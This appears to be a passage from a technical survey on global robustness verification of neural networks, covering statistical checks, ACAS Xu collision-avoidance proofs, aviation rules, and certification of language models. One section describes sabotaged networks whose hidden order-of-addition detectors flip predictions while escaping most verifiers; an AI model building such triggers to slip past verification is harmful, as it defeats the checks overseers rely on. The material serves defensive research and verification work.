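Replacing the local proof with random perturbations takes much less computation but gives a much weaker check. Suppose a classifier's margin is a weighted sum of 3,072 inputs, and every weight has size w. The worst change within an ℓ∞ radius of ε lowers the margin by 3,072wε, while random changes within the same ball shift it with a standard deviation of only 32wε. If the margin is 1,536wε, an attacker can flip the class with half the permitted change, but a random perturbation would have to shift the margin by 48 standard deviations.

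*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) samples at both levels to estimate, for a chosen class, the probability that a random perturbation changes the network's confidence by less than a set amount. The inner check comes from *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021), which perturbs an image at random, records the confidence in wrong classes, and uses a normal distribution to estimate how often that confidence would be high enough to matter. The result therefore depends on the normal distribution being accurate far into its tail.

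They tested a CIFAR-10 network with about 800,000 parameters on 100 images per class, with a radius of 0.04. Each class took less than 21 minutes. Scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes, but all the aeroplane images showed an Airbus A320-200.

These differences are far smaller than the tool's stated error tolerance of 5 percentage points. Levy and colleagues put the chance of exceeding that tolerance below 0.16% for every class, but they apply Hoeffding's inequality to a range of five standard deviations either side of the observed scores, and the inequality requires a range certain to contain every score. With the full range of 0 to 1, it gives no guarantee for 100 images, and 99.9% confidence would require 1,521 images.

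Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, propose a simpler quantity called tower robustness: the probability that the network correctly classifies a random point in the ball around a random input. For each input, an exact binomial test checks whether the misclassified share of the ball is at most κ. At κ = 10% and a 10% significance level, 22 correct answers in a row are enough. If a share P of inputs pass, tower robustness is at least

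(1 − κ)(P − α)/(1 + α)

where α is the significance level. With both settings at 10%, this cannot exceed 73.6%, so higher guarantees need stricter settings.

The inner check uses sampling, but a proof of local robustness can replace it where one is available, since a correctly classified and locally robust input scores 100%. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, the best of six training methods had a lower bound on tower robustness above 90.6%, while a network trained for provable robustness was among the lowest. The ranking reflects the measure's tolerance of adversarial examples that fill little of a ball's volume. If they made up 0.001% of every ball, no input would be locally robust, yet tower robustness could be 99.999%.

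### Finding rare failures

Multi-level splitting can estimate probabilities too small for plain sampling. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applies it to neural networks.

1. Draw random points and score each by how close it comes to a violation, for instance by the best rival logit minus the correct one.
2. Keep the top 10% and set the next level at the lowest score among them.
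3. Copy the survivors and move each copy by a random walk that never drops below the level.
4. Repeat until the level reaches a violation, then multiply the surviving fractions.

If each of fifteen levels keeps 10% of the samples, the estimated probability is 10⁻¹⁵. Of 500 properties tested on a small collision-detection network, 172 can be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about 3 seconds each. Plain sampling took about 3 minutes and 10 billion points per property and missed eight. If splitting finds no violation, it stops at a preset minimum probability and returns zero, which does not prove that no violation exists. Webb and colleagues warn that the method may be unsuitable against a capable attacker, who could find violations rarer than that minimum.

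*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* uses splitting for the inner check on a network that recognises handwritten characters. An input passes if the share of violating points in its ball is below a threshold. Splitting is too slow to run on every input, so the method runs it on 60 characters and fits a line relating those results to a faster estimate based on the normal distribution. It uses the line to estimate the values for the other 740.

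| Permitted violating share of the ball | Characters that pass |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 95.0% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 86.4% |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 73.5% |

This took just under two hours. In a similar time, plain sampling handled 25 characters and found no violations at the two stricter thresholds. Local robustness corresponds to a threshold of zero, where the pass rate could be much lower than 73.5%.

### Generators as specifications

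Sampling requires a distribution of realistic inputs, and a test set contains only a limited number of them. The inputs in the character experiment came from a probabilistic program, which generates a new character of a requested class by drawing random values from a hierarchy of distributions. Experts can build their knowledge of the subject into this hierarchy.

Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, use a neural generator G that turns random noise z into an image of class c. Their definition also places the ball in the noise:

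P(for all z′: if ‖z − z′‖ ≤ ε, then class(f(G(z′))) = c) ≥ 1 − δ

The inner check is a proof about the generator and classifier joined into one network. Fijalkow and Gupta estimate that 10,000 checks would give a precision of 0.01, but each takes from dozens of seconds to a few minutes, so they searched for violations instead and found some within a minute.

They also measured plain accuracy on digits from a generator trained on rotated, sheared and shifted images. Eight classifiers that scored above 99% on the MNIST test set scored between 92.8% and 97.7% on these digits. The generator may have caused some of the errors. When five people judged 100 generated digits, four of the digits were unrecognisable or misidentified.

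The main objection is that the guarantee depends on how well the generator represents real inputs. If 5% of real inputs are of a kind it never produces, a failure rate of 1% on generated inputs could mean a rate of about 6% on real ones. Fijalkow and Gupta trained two generators on separate halves of a larger digit collection and got similar results from both. This suggests that the choice of training images matters little, but two generators trained in the same way on the same kind of handwriting could miss the same kinds of input.

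Because this definition places the ball in the noise, a classifier could also satisfy it and still be easy to attack. Ordinary adversarial examples add pixel patterns that a generator may never produce. The character experiment avoids this problem by perturbing the pixels of the generated images. *GREAT Score* (2023) also measures robustness to pixel changes around generated images, but only in ℓ2. Its rankings of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks largely agreed with rankings based on attacks.

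### Counting unsafe inputs

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) is about counting the inputs in a region that violate a property, where inputs have a fixed number of decimal places. Its exact method calls a verifier twice on a region, once to look for an unsafe input and once for a safe one. If the verifier finds both, the method halves the region and repeats.

Suppose the small two-input network must always answer A, so every input in class B is unsafe. The right half of the square is safe and the lower left quarter is unsafe, apart from ties on its edge. The diagonal boundary crosses the upper left quarter. Cutting that quarter into four equal squares leaves two that are mixed, meaning they contain both safe and unsafe inputs. Each further round of cutting doubles the number of mixed squares but halves their total area. After five rounds, 32 mixed squares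 cover 0.8% of the area, which puts the unsafe share between 37.1% and 37.9%, around the true value of 37.5%.

Marzari and colleagues prove that counting a network's unsafe inputs exactly is #P-complete. The proof translates a 3-SAT formula into a network with exactly one unsafe input for each satisfying assignment, so counting the unsafe inputs counts the satisfying assignments. For networks with two layers of 32 units, their exact counter took more than three hours when the network had two inputs and did not finish within 24 hours when it had five.

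Their approximate method, CountingProVe, repeatedly splits the region so that each side has about half of the unsafe inputs found by sampling, and keeps one side at random. When the region is small enough, it counts exactly and scales the result up. Each unsafe input remains after s splits with probability 2⁻ˢ, so the scaled count is correct on average, however uneven the splits. Dividing it by 2^β makes the probability of an overestimate at most 2^−β, by Markov's inequality. The smallest result of r runs is too high only if all of them are, which happens with probability at most 2^(−βr). With β = 0.02 and 350 runs, that is 0.8%. Applying the method to the safe inputs also gives an upper bound. Both bounds hold together with at least 98.4% confidence, slightly less than the 99% in the paper.

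One ACAS Xu property requires that "clear of conflict" never have the highest score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The property fails for 34 of the 45 networks, and a yes-or-no verifier cannot rank them. For one of these networks, CountingProVe took four hours to bound the share of inputs that violate the property between 2.35% and 5.22%. Running the network on about 12,000 random inputs would take seconds and, by Hoeffding's inequality, give an equally narrow interval at the same confidence. CountingProVe's lower bound could be more useful when violations are very rare, because an error of one percentage point is then too large.

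Splitting also shows where the unsafe inputs are, which could help a designer block them. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) returns a list of boxes, each with at most a set fraction of unsafe points. The evidence for each box is a sample with no failures. Having 99.9% confidence that all 1,000 boxes in a list are at most 0.5% unsafe takes about 2,800 sampled points per box.

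These counts concern properties of a single run of the network. With two copies of the network, the same methods could count pairs of nearby inputs that receive different classes. This would double the number of inputs for an ACAS Xu network from five to ten, and the exact counter already ran out of time with five.

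## Whole-domain guarantees in deployed systems

An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, each with a fixed range, so engineers can divide its whole input domain into cells and run a verifier on each one. An image classifier's input domain is too large to check this way. ACAS Xu networks are used to save memory, because the original lookup tables need about 4 gigabytes and flight computers typically have a few hundred megabytes. The neural versions discussed below are research prototypes of systems meant for aircraft.

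### Tiling the ACAS Xu domain

*Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a worked MATLAB example from MathWorks, tiles the input domain of one of the 45 networks.

1. Cut each input's range into 12 equal slices. This gives 12⁵, or 248,832, cells. Each spans about 5,060 feet of distance, 30° of each angle and roughly 100 feet per second of each aircraft's speed.
2. Run the network at the centre of each cell and record its advisory.
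3. Ask a verifier whether the network gives the same advisory everywhere in the cell.

The third step took 16 seconds and proved 88,334 cells, or 35.5% of the domain. The advisory in all of these cells is "clear of conflict", so the proof covers none of the situations in which the network advises a turn. The verifier found no violations in the other 160,498 cells but could not rule them out.

The suggested remedy is a finer grid, although cells on a decision boundary would still fail. Doubling the number of slices would multiply the number of cells by 32. Checking them at the same speed would take about nine minutes, so a finer grid is practical.

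The example also bounds how far the network's scores can vary within a cell, and the largest bound is 205,590. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) reports that the costs in the original tables jump from 0 to 15,000 at short range. If the network's scores use the same scale, the bound is too loose to be useful.

Close inputs can also lie in different cells, so MathWorks adds 31 more grids, each meant to be shifted by half a cell along some of the axes. Any two inputs less than half a cell apart on every axis would then share a cell in at least one grid. But the published code shifts the grids by a whole cell, which only reproduces cells of the first grid. The extra grids took eight minutes and left the largest bound unchanged. A weaker guarantee still holds. A straight line between two such inputs passes through at most six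 cells and the scores are continuous, so no score can change by more than six times the bound.

### Following the aircraft instead of the advisory

A change of advisory is dangerous only if one of the advisories leads to a collision. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore keep the cells with several possible advisories and calculate what could happen next (*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2019). They tested two simplified open-source systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu. VerticalCAS issues advisories to climb or descend, and HorizontalCAS issues advisories to turn.

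The proof for VerticalCAS used 653,600 cells, which were smaller where the aircraft are at similar altitudes. A verifier listed every advisory that each of the nine networks could give in each cell, which took 5.5 hours of processor time. The rest of the proof follows the encounter second by second.

1. Start with every cell in which the other aircraft is 40 seconds from losing horizontal separation.
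2. For each cell and each advisory possible there, calculate the range of positions and speeds one second later.
3. Mark every cell that overlaps this range as reachable, and repeat.
4. Stop when the set of reachable cells no longer changes or includes a near collision, meaning less than 100 feet of vertical and 500 feet of horizontal separation.

Suppose the aircraft with the system is climbing at 0 to 2 feet per second, and the other aircraft is flying level 200 to 210 feet above it. In the model, an advisory to descend produces a downward acceleration of 12.2 feet per second squared. One second later, the vertical separation is between 204.1 and 216.1 feet, and every cell that overlaps this range becomes reachable.

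No near collision was reachable. When horizontal separation was lost, the aircraft were always at least 390 feet apart vertically. The reachable set stopped changing 29 seconds later, so the guarantee holds indefinitely. Verifying HorizontalCAS took 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time, and showed that its aircraft stayed at least 1,046 feet apart.

This guarantee is more useful than proving that the advisory is constant in each cell, but it depends on a model of the pilots and aircraft. VerticalCAS could still be proved safe when accelerations differed from their assumed values by up to 5 feet per second squared, but not when they differed by up to 6. With a three-second pilot delay, near collisions became reachable because the network kept reversing its advice after the pilot had ignored it. With a rule against repeated reversals, the system could be proved safe again. HorizontalCAS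 could not be proved safe when both aircraft flew at the same speed. The method overestimates what can happen, so these failures don't show that the aircraft would collide.

To account for robustness to sensor error, Julian and Kochenderfer extended each HorizontalCAS cell by 5% of the distance to the other aircraft before listing the advisories the network could give there. The extended cells overlap in the same way that lets local proofs be combined. Listing the advisories took about 100 times as long, and the safety proof failed. In many cells, the network could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn whatever its previous advisory, so it might alternate between them until the aircraft met.

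### A lookup table for the cells that fail

Another design keeps part of the original table. Damour and colleagues divide the inputs into boxes whose corners are neighbouring entries in the table. A box passes if the table gives every advisory that the network can give there. The system stores the table's entries for the boxes that fail. In flight, a small program checks whether the current input lies in a stored box. If it does, the system uses the table; otherwise, it runs the network.

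Boxes on a decision boundary can pass because the network may choose any advisory the table gives there. In 87% of boxes the table gives only one advisory, so the network has to match it. The result guarantees that the network agrees with a specification, which the definitions of global robustness do not guarantee.

Damour and colleagues verified only the case where the aircraft have already lost vertical separation and fly at constant speeds of 438 and 414 feet per second. This left three inputs and 304,000 boxes. A fast, incomplete verifier took about a quarter of an hour per network, and complete solvers then spent 48 to 63 hours on the boxes it could not settle. Covering all five inputs would require about 36.8 billion boxes, which would take more than 600 years on one machine at the same rate. The researchers argue that the chosen speeds are the worst case most of the time, but the proof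 does not cover the exceptions.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, replace the boxes with single points. They run the network at every point of the table's grid and store the correct advisory wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the system first rounds each input to the nearest grid point, so it never runs the network at an untested input.

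| System | Grid points | Network correct | Networks plus stored corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 4.8 MiB |
| Vertical | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 223 MiB |

The combined system always gives the table's advisory for the nearest grid point. It is not globally robust, since a tiny change can move an input closer to a different grid point with a different advisory. The original tables interpolate between neighbouring scores, so rounding inputs to the nearest grid point also changes the system's behaviour between grid points.

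Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB that ACAS X needs, but their systems are simplified versions with much smaller tables. The networks also learn only which advisory is best, not the scores. A plain table with one byte per grid point would hold the same information in 2.1 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the networks with their corrections. A more compact file format would shrink the vertical system to an estimated 20 MiB. At this scale, the networks save little or no memory. They might save more on the full ACAS Xu table, which has far more points, but nobody has built this design at that size.

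### What aviation regulators ask for

The 2024 machine learning guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, requires applicants to verify that a model remains stable under expected disturbances, such as sensor noise, across its operational design domain, meaning all the conditions in which it is supposed to work. Applicants must demonstrate this with verification cases that include ordinary conditions, edge cases and corner cases, but the guidance does not demand a mathematical proof for every input. EASA calls formal methods promising for showing robustness in adverse conditions but considers them currently "limited to local evaluations", although the tiling proofs for small networks already go beyond local evaluation.

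Separate requirements apply to the program that runs on the aircraft. Applicants must show that converting or compressing the trained model preserves its properties, assess any differences between the training computer and the one used for verification, and retest the stability of the final version. They can skip the comparison of computers if they verify all the properties on the target platform. Graphics processors still need their own guidance, partly because the timing of their operations can vary from run to run.

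These are early rules. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer), EASA will at first exclude machine learning from components at the two most critical assurance levels. This would probably exclude a collision-avoidance network, because a wrong advisory could be catastrophic. The US Federal Aviation Administration works case by case and has agreed on what evidence it will accept for a small Collins Aerospace network that recommends cruising altitudes. That network has a low assurance level, and a pilot can ignore its advice. EASA (2026) has since proposed extending its guidance to cover reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. Public comments closed in August 2026.

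Christensen and colleagues argue that their design meets several of EASA's requirements automatically, because the check covers every input that the network can receive. Engineers could also repeat the check on the flight computer to cover the target hardware. On the workstation's processor, a complete check takes less than a minute for the horizontal system, at about 20 microseconds per input, and about half an hour for the vertical system, at about 46 microseconds per input.

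### When rounding breaks a proof

Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Neural networks add long lists of numbers, and the order depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. On parallel hardware, the order can also change between runs.

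Many verifiers allow for rounding by following one order of addition and rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Szász and colleagues prove that the resulting range contains the exact sum. It also contains the program's result if the program adds in the same order. But if the program may add the numbers in any order, its result can fall outside the range.

The sabotaged networks from the first section exploit this with hidden detectors. One detector adds 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴ in single precision, which gives a total of 512. If the computer starts with 2²⁴ instead, rounding removes each added 1 and the total is 0. A verifier that follows the first order treats the total as always 512, but the attacker's network reverses its predictions whenever the total is 0.

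Szász and colleagues added several detectors to an MNIST network with 98.11% accuracy. They ran the networks with order-of-addition detectors in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, CPUs and GPUs, and batches of one or ten images. They then ran ten verifier set-ups on the networks, a few of which were the same tool with different settings.

| What triggers the hidden behaviour | Environments where it appeared | Set-ups that missed it |
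|---|---|---|
| Single or double precision | one of the two precisions | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

With the easiest order detector, the network classified 98.11% of images correctly when PyTorch ran it on a graphics processor in batches of ten, but only 0.11% when PyTorch ran it on one image at a time. The hardest trigger never fired in these environments. Szász and colleagues still count the missed detections as failures, because it is very hard to list all the orders a complex system might use.

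The tested tools check local robustness, but a global proof about exact arithmetic has the same gap. How much the gap matters in practice depends on who supplied the network. In single precision, a standard bound on the rounding error of a sum of n numbers, added in any order, is about (n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For a unit with 561 inputs whose terms' absolute values sum to 10, the error is at most about 0.0003. A verifier could allow for this error at every layer and lose little precision on an ordinary network. For the detector above, the bound is about 1,026, so the verifier would no longer prove that the total is always 512.

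Such an allowance still assumes that the hardware performs ordinary additions and multiplications at a known precision. Szász and colleagues suggest that a practical verifier will need strong assumptions of this kind, such as a fixed order of operations that it can follow exactly. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point and has a bounded rounding error.

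Modelling the arithmetic exactly can raise the complexity of verification. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026), Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer prove that verification in fixed-point arithmetic is PSPACE-complete for properties of individual bits, which places it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. But they show that it remains NP-complete for linear properties, such as those used in robustness queries.

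### Errors in the certifier

Networks that abstain when they lack a certificate run their certifier on every input, so an error in that program can produce false guarantees in use. One source of error is power iteration, which estimates a layer's norm from below by repeated multiplication. For example, a layer that doubles its first input and leaves its second unchanged has norm 2, but the first two estimates starting from the vector (0.1, 1) are 1.01 and 1.19. If the program stopped there, the certified radius would be 68% too large.

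A safer method approaches the norm from above. The square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries is never smaller than the matrix's norm, and for this layer it is 2.24. Applying the same formula to WᵀW, where W is the weight matrix, and taking a square root gives 2.03, and another round gives 2.001. Stopping early overestimates the norm, which makes the radius too small and is therefore safe.

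Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) wrote a certifier for globally robust networks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that the code meets its specification. This addresses both programming mistakes and unsafe approximations such as power iteration. The proof does not cover rounding in the network that supplies the logits, so a complete guarantee must also account for that rounding.

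Even with a correct certifier and a fully modelled computer, a guarantee holds only if the stored weights don't change. Radiation can flip bits in memory, and an attacker may be able to flip them deliberately. Wurm studies the problem of proving that a network stays safe for every combination of weights within given ranges. A unit then multiplies an unknown weight by an unknown input, so the conditions are no longer linear and the guess-and-check procedure for ordinary verification does not apply. For ReLU networks, the problem is as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial conditions holds for all real numbers. Without ReLUs, ordinary verification takes polynomial time, but finding out whether a change in the weights can cause a violation is still as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution.

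## Language models

The collision-avoidance proofs rely on a small number of numerical inputs and a meaningful distance between them. Language models have neither, since they read text as tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary), and even a short text has far more possible versions than any program could check.

A classifier that labels prompts safe or harmful, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Each has about 10⁷ neighbours that differ from it in one token, and about 5 × 10¹³ that differ in two. Checking one prompt against every single-token change takes about ten million runs, which is feasible for a small classifier, but doing the same for every prompt is impossible.

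### One token at a time

If a global robustness property requires that changing a single token never changes the class, a classifier that satisfies it must put all prompts of the same length in one class. Any prompt of 100 tokens can be turned into any other by replacing one token at a time, and the class stays the same at each step. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ such prompts. If the property also covers inserting and deleting tokens, prompts of every length must be in the same class.

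This is the discrete version of the walk between two images, and the same halving search finds a violation. The search starts from one prompt labelled safe and another labelled harmful, and takes at most seven runs to reach two prompts that differ in one token and have different labels.

Abstention and confidence thresholds remove the contradiction, as they do for images, but they rule out more useful predictions for text. Images near a decision boundary are often ambiguous, so a classifier loses little by declining to label them. "Write a program that blocks ransomware" and "Write a program that spreads ransomware" differ in one word, and neither is ambiguous. At a radius of one token, the abstention definition requires the classifier to decline at least one of them or give both the same label. Under the asymmetric confidence property, the classifier can't be confident about either unless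 the labels match.

A verifier that can only run the model, without reading its weights, also needs far too many runs. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026), the number of runs needed in the worst case grows in proportion to the number of possible prompts. As with local queries on images, this is because any prompt the verifier skips could be the one exception.

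### Specifying "the same meaning"

Designers want prompts with the same meaning to get the same label. Nobody has a formal definition of "the same meaning", and a good model has to react when a single word such as "not" changes the meaning. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, say that defining a tractable and meaningful neighbourhood for text is an open problem. Researchers instead certify one of several substitute properties.

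| Neighbourhood | What a certificate guarantees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token edits | No change of up to k tokens alters the class | Includes edits that reverse the meaning, excludes long paraphrases |
| Synonym sets | No combination of listed substitutions alters the class | Depends on the list, which ignores context |
| Embedding distance | No vector within r of the prompt's vector alters the class | Most of these vectors match no text |

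Synonym certificates come closest to covering the whole input domain. *CluCERT* (2025) builds its synonym lists from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and adds specialist vocabulary and words with similar embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent text inside a model). A 20-word sentence with five synonyms for each word has nearly 4 × 10¹⁵ variants, so these certificates can cover a great deal of text.

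A classifier can be made globally robust to synonyms by construction. If every word belongs to exactly one synonym set, the classifier can replace each word with a fixed representative of its set before reading the prompt. All variants of any prompt then become the same input and get the same class, so no verifier is needed. Real synonym sets overlap, however. "Hard" can mean "difficult" or "solid", so a classifier that treats synonyms as interchangeable must also treat "difficult" and "solid" as interchangeable, and longer chains of synonyms connect unrelated words in the same way.

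Certificates for synonyms can also be vacuous. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) certifies recurrent models, which read text one token at a time, for contexts of any length. The researchers fine-tuned three networks of one type for this purpose. Two ended up giving every document the same class, so all their correct answers were certified, and the third had no certificates. For an ordinarily trained model, attacks lowered accuracy from about 87% to about 50% and the method certified nothing, so the model's robust accuracy could be anywhere between 0% and about 50%.

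Using embedding distance lets researchers apply verifiers built for images, but a suitable radius is hard to choose. If the radius is smaller than the distance between any two prompts' embeddings, no two prompts are neighbours and every classifier satisfies even the plain definition. A radius large enough to include synonyms may also include opposites, because words that occur in similar contexts, such as "increase" and "decrease", tend to have nearby embeddings. *NLP Verification* (2024) found that verified regions can contain sentences with the wrong meaning, and recommends that researchers report how often this happens.

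### Lipschitz bounds for transformers

A Lipschitz bound would certify each prompt from its margin, with distance measured between embeddings. Most language models are transformers, whose central operation is attention. Attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over the tokens, where the weights are a softmax of dot products between their vectors. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that this operation has no global Lipschitz constant.

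A case with three tokens shows why. Let each token be a single number, with values x, s and −s. In the average for the first token, a token with value v gets a weight proportional to e^(xv). At x = 0 the weights are equal and the average is 0. The slope there is

(1 + 2s²)/3

which is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. The further apart the other tokens are, the faster the weight shifts from one to the other as x moves away from 0, and nothing limits how far apart they can be.

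The theorem applies only to unbounded inputs. A deployed model has a finite vocabulary and a limited context, so its vectors are bounded, and Kim and colleagues note that attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on any bounded domain. The difficulty is the constant's size, since known bounds grow with the length of the text and the norm of its vectors, according to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026). Kim and colleagues also designed a form of attention that uses squared distances instead of dot products and has a finite constant even on unbounded inputs. In ℓ∞, their bound on this constant grows only with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

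In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy transformers lose when their Lipschitz constant is kept small. They capped the norms of the weight matrices after every training step, rescaled attention, removed layer normalisation, and averaged each block's output with its input instead of adding the two. Accuracy in the table is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly from the preceding text.

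| Parameters | Text | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | Shakespeare | below 2 | 60% |
| 145 million | internet | 10 | 21.2% |
| 145 million | internet | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 145 million | internet | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| Unconstrained baseline | internet | none | 39.4% |

The model with a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ needed four times as much training text as the baseline to match it. The model's true Lipschitz constant is probably far smaller. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline.

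Even the bound of 10 is too weak to certify a prediction when one word changes. Newhouse and colleagues measure vectors by their root-mean-square value and limit embeddings to 1. Two embeddings of that size at right angles are about 1.4 apart, so the bound allows the logits to change by a root-mean-square value of 14. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a single logit could then change by more than 3,000. Agarwal and colleagues consider global Lipschitz limits a poor fit for language because such limits prevent attention from switching sharply between tokens, which many tasks require.

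### Decidability

For some idealised transformers, no algorithm can verify every property, however long it runs. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study encoders, which read a whole text and return one output. They ask whether at least one text, of any length, makes a given encoder output 1. Many verification questions take this form, with 1 standing for a violation.

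Sälzer and colleagues base their proof on a tiling puzzle, which specifies some kinds of tile, rules about which tiles may be neighbours, and the first and last tile. The task is to decide whether the tiles can fill a triangle of some finite size. They write a tiling as text, row by row. In the encoder, attention lets each position look up the neighbouring tile and the tile in the next row, and ReLU layers check the rules. The encoder outputs 1 exactly when the text is a valid tiling. No algorithm solves all such puzzles, so no algorithm can decide for every such encoder whether some input makes it output 1.

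The result requires texts of unlimited length and numbers whose precision grows with that length. It also assumes hardmax attention, which uses only the highest-scoring tokens, and it is unknown whether the proof extends to softmax.

Limiting the length of the text makes the question decidable, since a program could try every text. If the time allowed can grow polynomially with the maximum length, the problem is NP-complete. A pair of prompts that violates global robustness is just as easy to check by running the model on both, so global robustness for prompts of limited length is in co-NP, as it is for ReLU networks.

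Fixed-precision arithmetic also makes the question decidable, even without a length limit. Such an encoder can distinguish only a limited number of situations. If its positional encoding repeats, as many do, any long enough text contains a segment whose removal doesn't change the output. So if any text makes the encoder output 1, a text of at most exponential length does too. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies a related model in which attention picks a single token and can be restricted to earlier ones. The length of the shortest text that such a transformer accepts can be doubly exponential in the transformer's size. Deciding whether it accepts any text is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that it can require an exponential amount of memory.

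Any deployed model has fixed precision and a context limit, so the undecidability theorem doesn't apply to it. The practical obstacle is the number of possible prompts.

### The largest certified models

The largest language model with a certified property in 2025 and 2026 appears to be Llama-3.3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters. Its certificates come from the verifier BEAVER (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), which bounds the probability that the model's response to a given prompt passes a fixed test, such as a toxicity classifier. Each certificate covers one prompt.

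BEAVER explores the tree of possible responses and always extends the most probable unfinished one. Suppose the complete responses it has found that pass the test have a total probability of 0.60, and those that fail have a total of 0.15. The remaining 0.25 is unexplored, so the probability of passing lies between 0.60 and 0.85. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if this probability is below 0.9, so they can already certify this prompt as risky.

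Wadhwa and colleagues tested 300 prompts designed to provoke toxic text, with responses of at most 32 tokens. For Llama-3.3-70B, BEAVER certified 279 prompts as risky and 1 as safe, and left 20 undecided. Verification took about two minutes per prompt on average across the five models tested. Each certificate applies only to the exact prompt tested. They also combine certificates at sampled prompts into a statistical guarantee. On a task designed to make models reveal leaked email addresses, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in their distribution are risky for each model.

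A guarantee for every prompt exists for a system built on Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, wanted to keep a medical chatbot on topic. They trained a small second model, the guide, on medical text only. If L(y|x) is the large model's probability of giving response y to prompt x, and G(y) is the guide's probability of y without seeing the prompt, the system returns a response of N tokens only if

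L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y)

where k is a chosen constant. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times, and then declines. Each attempt returns y with probability at most 2^(kN) · G(y), so the whole system returns it with probability at most T times that. The prompt x does not appear in this limit, so the limit holds for every prompt, including any jailbreak that an attacker might invent. For a response of 20 tokens to which the guide gives an average probability of 2⁻¹⁰ per token, with k = 5 and T = 1, the limit is 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

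The guarantee reduces accuracy. On a medical benchmark, the score fell from 73.4% for the unrestricted model to 66.7% when every off-topic response in a test set had to have a probability below 10⁻⁵, and to 47.7% when the limit was 10⁻¹⁰. The limit also applies to each response separately. If an off-topic answer has a million wordings, a limit of 10⁻⁵ on each does not bound their total probability below 1. The system can also give harmful medical advice while staying on topic, because the guide may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings.

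Proofs about how a transformer performs over its whole input domain exist only for very small models. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of transformers trained to find the largest number in a short list. They shortened the proofs by using what they had learned about each network's internal algorithm. The main obstacle to extending the proofs to larger models was an accumulation of small errors with no structure that a proof could use.

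### The dispute over guarantees for general-purpose models

Some researchers think that powerful AI systems should have quantitative safety guarantees anyway. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a design with three components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. The world model can leave out much, as long as it covers every effect relevant to the specification and errs on the side of caution. The VerticalCAS proof has this structure, with a model of how aircraft move and a specification that rules out near collisions.

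In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes an automated method that extracted an algorithm for addition from a neural network as Python code. His team then proved in Dafny that the code adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. He calls this a toy example, but argues that it makes his proposed law more realistic. The law would ban artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, much as existing law bans selling drugs without them.

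Critics answer that the necessary specifications and world models do not exist for most of the harms people fear. Unlike addition, "do not help anyone cause harm" has no exact definition. Physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of symbolic rules, and even with such rules a proof would need accurate data about the state of the world. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says some proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He welcomes formally verified software but does not think it can replace other work on AI safety.

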